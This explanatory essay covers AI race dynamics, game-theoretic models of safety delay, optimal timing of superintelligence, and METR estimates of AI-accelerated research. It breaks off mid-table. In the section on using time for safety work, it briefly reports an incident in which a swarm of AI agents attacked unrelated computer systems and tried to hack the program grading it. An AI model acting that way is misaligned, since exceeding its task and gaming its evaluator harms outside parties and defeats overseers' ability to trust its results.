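# Does the AI transition need aligned incentives, collective action and guardrails?

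## What does it mean to align incentives, act collectively and set guardrails?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from assisting people to matching or exceeding them at most intellectual work, including AI research. It is driven by a handful of companies, called frontier developers, that train the most capable models and compete to release them first. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The technology may bring large gains in medicine, science and income, but it may also bring a catastrophe, for example if people lose control of systems they no longer understand. On one view, getting the gains without the catastrophe requires incentives that reward caution, joint restraint by companies and governments, and firm limits that bind all of them.

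Three separate claims make up this view, and each could turn out to be false:

- **Developers' present rewards favour too much speed.** This fails if customers, courts and reputation already make haste expensive, or if coming first is worth little.
- **No single developer or country can correct this alone.** This fails if rivals would slow down behind a cautious leader, or if the leader is far enough ahead to wait.
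- **Good incentives are not enough without firm limits.** This fails if rewards and penalties could lead every developer to the safe choice by themselves.

All three concern what is necessary, not what is sufficient. Someone can hold that a safe transition needs common limits without promising that those limits will make it safe. Critics who think coordination is useless or harmful deny the view. Critics who think it is far too little, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to control a very capable system at any speed, can accept every part of the view and still expect disaster. A transition without any limits might happen to go well, so "necessary" has to mean here that the odds are much worse without the measure.

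### A cost that falls on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chose it. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Most companies have reasons to make safe products, because buyers avoid dangerous goods, injured people sue, and regulators step in. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and the harm can reach people who never bought it, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver.

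A catastrophe is the extreme case, as some invented numbers show. Company A has a new model ready and is deciding whether to delay it for three months of further testing. A and its only rival, B, each expect $100 billion in future profits, which a catastrophe would wipe out. The testing would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion to A. But the delay would cost A $3 billion: $1 billion in postponed sales and $2 billion in customers lost to B. So A releases the model now, even though the delay would also have been worth $1 billion to B and would have reduced the danger to everyone else, whose losses don't appear in either company's accounts.

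In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calls this the hazard externality. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives an accumulated hazard of 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11 percent. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three developers each lose 0.25 percent of their future value for every month they wait. Deciding together, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the reduction, so it would require a reduction of 0.0075, even without rivalry over customers. Even if they decided together, the developers would delay too little from society's point of view, because Gan counts only what they themselves stand to lose.

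Dropping out does not protect a worried company either, because the catastrophe would hit it whoever caused it. Wioletta Dziuda, co-author of a model of such races, explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the company may as well take part and hope to win.

A's incentive to hurry depends a good deal on the $2 billion in customers it would lose by waiting. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If A's customers would wait three months, the delay would cost A $1 billion and bring it $1 billion in safety benefits. A would then have no reason to hurry, though the outside world would still bear a risk that A had not counted.

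### Three ways to change one decision

Aligned incentives are rewards and penalties that make a developer's most profitable choice also the safe one for everyone. (This differs from "aligning" an AI model, which means matching its goals to human wishes.) In the example, delay leaves A $2 billion worse off than release. Without taking away A's freedom to choose, a penalty of more than $2 billion for releasing without the tests would make delay more profitable, and so would a government contract of the same value open only to tested models.

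Collective action can remove A's largest cost of waiting, which is the customers it loses because B carries on. If both companies wait, neither loses customers. Each gives up $1 billion in postponed sales, but the chance of catastrophe falls by two percentage points instead of one, and each comes out $1 billion ahead. In a collective action problem like this one, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. An agreement between A and B could solve the problem without changing the price of haste. If B is in another country, beyond the authority of the courts and regulators in A's country, an agreement between governments may be the only way to reach it.

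A guardrail is a rule, test or limit that constrains what developers may build or release, whatever their incentives. For example, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that outside testers examine every model above a certain threshold of computing power, as aviation authorities examine aircraft. They would look for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that failed, however much its developer would profit from an early release.

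A limit is worth adding to a penalty mainly because someone has to set the penalty in advance and may set it too low. If an early release turns out to be worth $10 billion, A will pay a $2.5 billion charge and release early anyway. The threat of damages after a disaster is a weaker deterrent still, because a company that believes its model is harmless doesn't expect to pay them, and a bankrupt company can't. Limits can fail too. A badly designed test would delay harmless models for three months and let a dangerous one through. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the knowledge to weigh such trade-offs, and that people tend to understand a technology's effects only when it is too late to manage them easily.

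The remedies overlap in practice. A common rule that limits every developer at once is a guardrail, and it also solves A's problem with B, because B has to wait as well.

### Two games that look alike

Whether a promise alone is enough for A and B depends on the structure of their choice. Game theorists write such choices as tables. The first table below uses the numbers already given, in billions of dollars, and shows each outcome relative to both releasing now.

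| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A +1, B +1 | A −2, B +3 |
| **A releases now** | A +3, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 0 by releasing and loses 2 by delaying. Releasing is better for A by 2 in either case, and B reasons in the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both release and end up with 0 when they could each have had 1 by delaying. Laboratory studies of AI races often use games with a similar temptation. In the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more in every round whatever the rival does, and the only downside is the risk of a later setback for whoever is ahead.

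Suppose instead that a single untested model on the market is enough to cause the disaster, so the risk falls by four points if both companies delay but doesn't fall at all if only one does.

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A +3, B +3 | A −3, B +2 |
| **A releases now** | A +2, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B delays, A does best to delay too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B releases, A does best to release. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, and both companies prefer the one where both delay. Doubt about whether the other will delay can keep them from reaching it. With these numbers, A should delay only if it thinks B is at least 75 percent likely to delay.

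Which remedies work depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because A gains $2 billion by breaking its word even if it is certain that B will keep its own. Only enforcement helps, meaning a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain or an authority that can stop the release. In the assurance game, neither side needs to punish the other as long as each can see what the other is doing, so the useful tools are information and verification (checking that the other party is keeping to an agreement). Small penalties also have more effect there. A $1 billion charge for early release would not change A's choice in the first table, but in the second it lowers the confidence A needs in B from 75 to 50 percent.

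Changing the payoffs can turn one game into the other. Askell and colleagues think several conditions favour cooperation, including a large shared gain from it, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small advantage for one that doesn't cooperate when others do. Each of these three corresponds to an entry in the tables. If the value of a joint delay in the first table rose from $1 billion to more than $3 billion, the game would become an assurance game. Which game the companies face therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe an untested model is, and on whether they agree about that.

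### Racing and pacing

Real developers choose a speed month after month, rather than making a single release decision. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible because rivals may otherwise get ahead. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on the tools for pacing, and several chief executives have since called for a slower pace.

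Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make these terms precise with a model of two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, at a speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed between those limits. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard tends to grow with the distance. Racing means moving at speed one, pausing means speed zero, and pacing means advancing along the threshold at its speed. If firms pause after crossing the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh find that either racing or pacing can be self-sustaining, which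 resembles the assurance game.

### The pace in late 2026

In that picture, the outcome depends on how fast capabilities advance relative to safety. This has become pressing because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which is called automated AI research. Its full form, in which AI improves AI with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement. Unless automated research speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, the gap between the two will grow.

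The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

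The estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's benchmark index is rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. The assessors disclose at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

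A doubled pace also does not show that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. The doubling is evidence against the idea that a shortage of computing power for experiments already cancels out the benefit of the extra labour, though that shortage could still slow progress later.

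METR's second measure, the time horizon, covers the whole field. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, which is an eightfold increase in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a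 systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

What the trend means for ordinary work is less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from such benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80 percent success rate. Models also did poorly on METR's own open-ended tests. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, so this weakness may slow full automation more than the coding results suggest.

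Even so, the trend on checkable tasks matters to company A. At a doubling time of four months, a rival that keeps going while A spends three months on tests will have models that handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The faster the field moves, the further A falls behind if it alone waits.

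## How much delay is safety worth?

Even if company A had no rival and one wise planner decided when the world should take the next step in AI, the planner would face a trade-off, because waiting postpones the benefits. Suppose a year's delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 1 percent, and going ahead today carries a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Going ahead is then worth 0.90 of a certain good outcome today, and waiting is worth 0.99 times the chance of survival after the delay. Waiting is better if that chance is above about 90.9 percent, which means the delay must cut the risk from 10 percent to below about 9.1 percent.

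Delay is easier to justify when the initial risk is higher. If a year's delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 1 percent and the risk today is 50 percent, the delay is worthwhile once it brings the risk below 49.5 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay can't be worthwhile, because even removing the risk completely would only make up for the lost time. So two people can weigh delay in the same way and still disagree about it because they have different estimates of the danger, the loss from waiting, or how much safer a year would make the world.

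### How much risk the gains could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI justify. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gained, so a planner would keep using AI. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and the planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the annual risk were 2 percent, it would be as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and the planner would never start.

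How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops using AI after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and an accumulated risk of 4 percent.

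In Jones's richer model, using AI is a single gamble that either kills everyone at once or brings permanent benefits. The table shows the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still choose to use AI rather than never use it.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
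| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, well-being today is 6 on a scale where unlimited consumption would give 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore be a modest improvement, and ordinary growth would deliver part of it anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a much higher risk of death.

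Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With much less discounting, the acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the middle row, because more is at stake. With the lower death rate as well, it rises above 90 percent, because many later generations would also enjoy the longer lives. Part of that increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a variant with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

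Jones compares using AI with never using it, so none of these figures is an argument against delay. A planner who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than give up AI should still wait a year, at a loss of 1 percent, if that cuts the risk from 20 to 19 percent. Jones also says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. A coding error distorted the original results, but with the code corrected in 2025, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

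### The deaths that delay allows

If AI could cure most diseases, people who die during a delay lose that chance, and about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this loss central to his case for moving fairly soon. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching at once gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if the chance of survival times 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk of death below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years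 of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure has attracted attention, but it has the same limitation as Jones's cutoffs. Bostrom's timing model is more relevant to delay. In it, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year until the launch, while safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk every year. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

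(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The formula gives these waiting times, in years:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
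| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Waiting is usually pointless if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens most of the waits because distant centuries of life then count for less. At a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, for example, the wait rises from 0.7 to 2.6 years.

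The calculation's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for short delays. It comes from spreading 40 remaining years evenly over everyone, although most of the people who die soon are old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that rate in the formula and safety work removing 10 percent of the risk a year, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6 percent, rather than 19 percent. So even on Bostrom's own terms, the loss from a short delay is close to the 1 percent in the opening example.

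Another objection starts from Bostrom's own remark that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His calculation therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live very long lives. Few people would accept the second bargain. Jones's models treat risk in the same way, and he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Treating it as worse would lower his cutoffs.

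Bostrom also leaves future generations for later work. If the survival of humanity is what matters, the main drawback of a year's delay is the chance that some other disaster strikes in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs AI risk against such background danger. With a background danger of 0.1 percent a year, the delay in the opening example would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below 9.9 percent. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

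The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. But people needn't see their interests that way. At 58, Haggstrom has fewer years left than Bostrom's average person, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances.

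### Having a system and building the next one

Waiting can also add danger from AI itself, because some of the risk comes from the models people already use. The discussion so far has counted only the other downsides of waiting, which would be right if all the risk came from the next launch.

State risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step risk, which some writers call transition risk, is the danger of building the next, stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances. State risk is roughly like driving a car with bad brakes, which is dangerous for as long as the car is on the road, while step risk is like crossing a blind junction, which is dangerous only during the crossing.

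A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. Suppose the current model carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a month, and building its successor carries a one-time risk of 3 percent. A twelve-month pause adds about 1.2 percentage points of state risk. To break even, research during the pause must cut the step risk from 3 to about 1.8 percent, unless it also makes the current model safer. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the same advance over more months. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged if nobody learns anything in the extra time.

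If state risk were the only kind, going faster could be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons. First, a civilisation that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years but just under 10 percent over 10 years. Second, faster growth makes people richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, and with faster growth the safer period arrives sooner. Faster growth can still increase the danger in the near term, as Goff (2025) explains in a summary of the model.

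How far this applies to AI depends on what speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of all technology, including safety technology. A race to build stronger models speeds up only one part of it. If safety research continues at its old pace, the dangerous stage begins sooner but doesn't necessarily get shorter.

Step risk weakens the argument further. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage on this point from the newer version of the paper. Running a set of dangerous experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged. But if two experiments in one year are more than twice as dangerous as one, faster growth increases the risk. That could easily be true of AI, since a developer that trains models in quick succession has less time to learn from each before starting the next.

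The best speed therefore lies somewhere between zero and the maximum. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in a world that already has dangerous technologies, but a weaker one against a delay of a year or two. A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, describes a world that faces little risk now but a very high peak later. If the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years carries a risk of about 1 percent, which is small compared with the benefit if the time lowers the peak from 20 percent to 15.

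### Learning while holding back

Waiting can also help by showing whether the technology is dangerous, even if it doesn't make the technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

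Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, and that a harmful technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 8 percent. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and moves on to the others as confidence grows, so adoption is slow at first and speeds up later.

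A less obvious result is that faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since a better language model can also write better disinformation. Faster growth also makes present output smaller relative to future output, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. Early on, the new technology's growing advantage can outweigh both effects, but not for long.

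The model assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can notice many misuses before adoption is widespread. If a harm appears only in large-scale use, society learns less while it delays adoption. The model also assumes that the economy survives a disaster, which fits disinformation or mass unemployment better than loss of control over AI. A decade without disaster using today's models would be weak evidence that a much stronger successor is safe. A planner can also follow the advice to delay adoption by limiting where people use AI, without slowing the companies that build it.

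### What would the time be used for?

All of these calculations depend on how much safer the world becomes during the wait, which depends in part on how much people spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates the best safety budget. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his baseline, he assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with these limits, and without counting future generations, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

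Jones repeated the exercise ten million times with different assumptions, and the best safety budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs, however, it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did too little to reduce it. Delay, like spending, is worthwhile only if safety research works.

Nobody has measured how well safety research works, as Gan emphasises. Gan's scenario takes its figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a developer puts all its computing power into safety research, the hazard halves in 2.9 months. At the usual 5 percent, the same parameters imply about eight months. If the developer pauses both safety and capabilities research and gives all its computing power to customers, a halving takes about 16 months, because only the learning that needs no dedicated computing power continues. The value of a pause can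 therefore vary severalfold depending on how the developer uses its computing power. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes about a year even with all the computing power devoted to it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that extra time for safety work is worth more now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. He thinks a pause then made little sense because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Today's models do show the relevant behaviour. In a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei believes one or two extra years spent on aligning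 models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Such experiments plausibly teach more than theory or work on much weaker models. Bostrom similarly expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the decisive system, because they can then probe it directly and use its abilities in their own work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, after which the easy problems run out.

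But the same reasoning can count against a pause now. If researchers learn most from the system that matters, and today's models are only its forerunners, the better time to pause is later. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up now and pause just before full release. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another pause when it would help.

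Bostrom's plan depends on being able to stop at the right moment. In his model the danger begins at launch, so researchers can safely examine a finished system in the laboratory. If training or internal use is already dangerous, a pause just before launch comes too late to avoid part of the risk. In Gan's account of the same trade-off, later research may be more productive and its results have less time to go out of date, but earlier models go without its protection. When AI systems help build their successors, the period for Bostrom's pause, after the decisive system exists but before it is used, may also be short and hard to recognise.

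Amodei's dismissal of a pause in 2023 is too sweeping for a different reason. His argument applies only to experiments on models, but safety also depends on laws, trained inspectors and ways for governments to check on each other. These take years to develop, and work on them could have started before the models of 2026 existed. His plan relies on outside evaluators and international verification, and both would be further along if that work had begun in earnest in 2023. But governments could have done much of it without a pause, and they might not have used the extra time if they had seen no alarming evidence.

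Amodei's claim that today's models are worth studying is better supported than his estimate of what a year or two would achieve. Gan calls the improved conditions for research a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on. Without such a number, a planner can still proceed without fixing the length of the delay in advance. In an extension of Bostrom's model, the planner tests the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, launches soon if it keeps passing, and waits longer if it fails. This does better than waiting without tests, even though the tests he assumes are crude and can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The gain also depends on whether the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

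## Why would competing developers take more risk than they would choose together?

Several AI developers each choose their own speed and precautions, and whoever comes first may gain a great deal. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out when competition leads developers to accept risks they would all rather avoid. One model is about how far teams cut precautions to win, another is about how firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, and a third is about how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept the delay.

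### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the AI. That team succeeds with probability s, using its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

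A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, not even their own. If one of n equally careful teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

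s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. Enmity lowers safety because it makes winning more valuable. Extra teams lower it because each team is then less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while a small advantage in the race still adds as much to its chance of winning.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2. Dropping all precautions then adds 1 to a team's score, while teams' abilities can differ by up to 2.

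| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of teams' abilities raises the risk here because teams can see when cutting precautions will help. A team that knows it is weak can make up for it by taking more risk. If all abilities are public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows, so two nearly equal teams give up almost all precautions.

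Extra teams and extra knowledge can sometimes make the race safer. Extra teams do so when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When enmity is low and ability matters little, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' abilities than if each knows only its own.

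The result about knowledge also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead settles the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that learning about rivals may lead states to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut corners if they are close. If luck also helps decide the winner, states gain less by cutting corners, and openness can make the race safer. Knowing how able a rival is also differs from knowing that it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that firms push the technology further when they are slower to learn that a rival has stopped.

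### Racing at an expected loss

Safety also takes money and computing power that developers could use to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Putting them into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

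Firms keep racing once there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, six firms have an equal chance of winning $100 billion if AGI goes well. Their haste has raised the chance of a catastrophe to 40 percent, and a catastrophe would destroy the $30 billion that each firm is already worth. Each firm then expects to gain $10 billion (a sixth of 60 percent of $100 billion) and to lose $12 billion (40 percent of $30 billion). All six would be better off if nobody reached AGI. But a firm that dropped out would give up the $10 billion and still face most of the expected loss, which is the drawback Dziuda described.

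This helps explain why some chief executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions. Bueno de Mesquita points out in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a firm can support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Racing is therefore weak evidence that an executive is insincere, though this argument doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

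The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. Extra resources reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each can also spend more on safety, but increase it when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

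Two other policies can help in some circumstances. One is to give a firm a way to commit credibly to a slower, safer course, which should lead its rivals to slow down too. The other is a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. How well either policy works depends on how rivals react, and in a third model that reaction can be small.

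### The price of one more month

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a developer will accept the delay. He models developers during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a fixed share of its computing power into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. One developer wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership, and every developer, including the winner, keeps a business worth B. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prize and all the businesses.

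The condition for accepting another month uses five quantities:

- **N** is the number of developers, three in the main scenario.
- **r** is the share of its future value that a developer loses by waiting a month, 0.25 percent.
- **κ** measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
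- **π** is the prize as a share of everything at stake, Π / (Π + NB). With three developers and a prize worth three times B, it is 50 percent.
- **V** is the value of a month, meaning how much the accumulated hazard falls if every developer takes one month longer. A V of 1 percent means that it falls by 0.01.

Under a common rule, everyone arrives a month later, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. The condition is then the one already given for developers who decide together:

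V ≥ r, which is 0.25 percent.

A developer that waits alone lowers the hazard by only V/3, as before, and now it also falls behind. Its chance of the prize drops by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three, which costs it 2.5 percent of its expected value. Together with the 0.25 percent for waiting, the month costs 2.75 percent. The developer therefore accepts it only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or V is at least 8.25 percent. For any number of developers, the condition is

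V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. The total, about 8.3 percent a month, is 33 times what the same developers would require if they decided together. With two developers, π is 60 percent and the total is 5.0 percent (0.5 + 4.5). With four, π is 43 percent and the total is 10.6 percent (1.0 + 9.6). An extra developer reduces the prize's share of the total value, but this matters less than having one more rival to take the prize from.

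### How fast the race goes

Over most of Gan's scenario, a month of delay removes more danger when research is fast than when it is slow. Developers therefore speed up until a month of delay removes as much danger as they require, so they race faster when they require more.

| | V required per month | Computing power in capabilities research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
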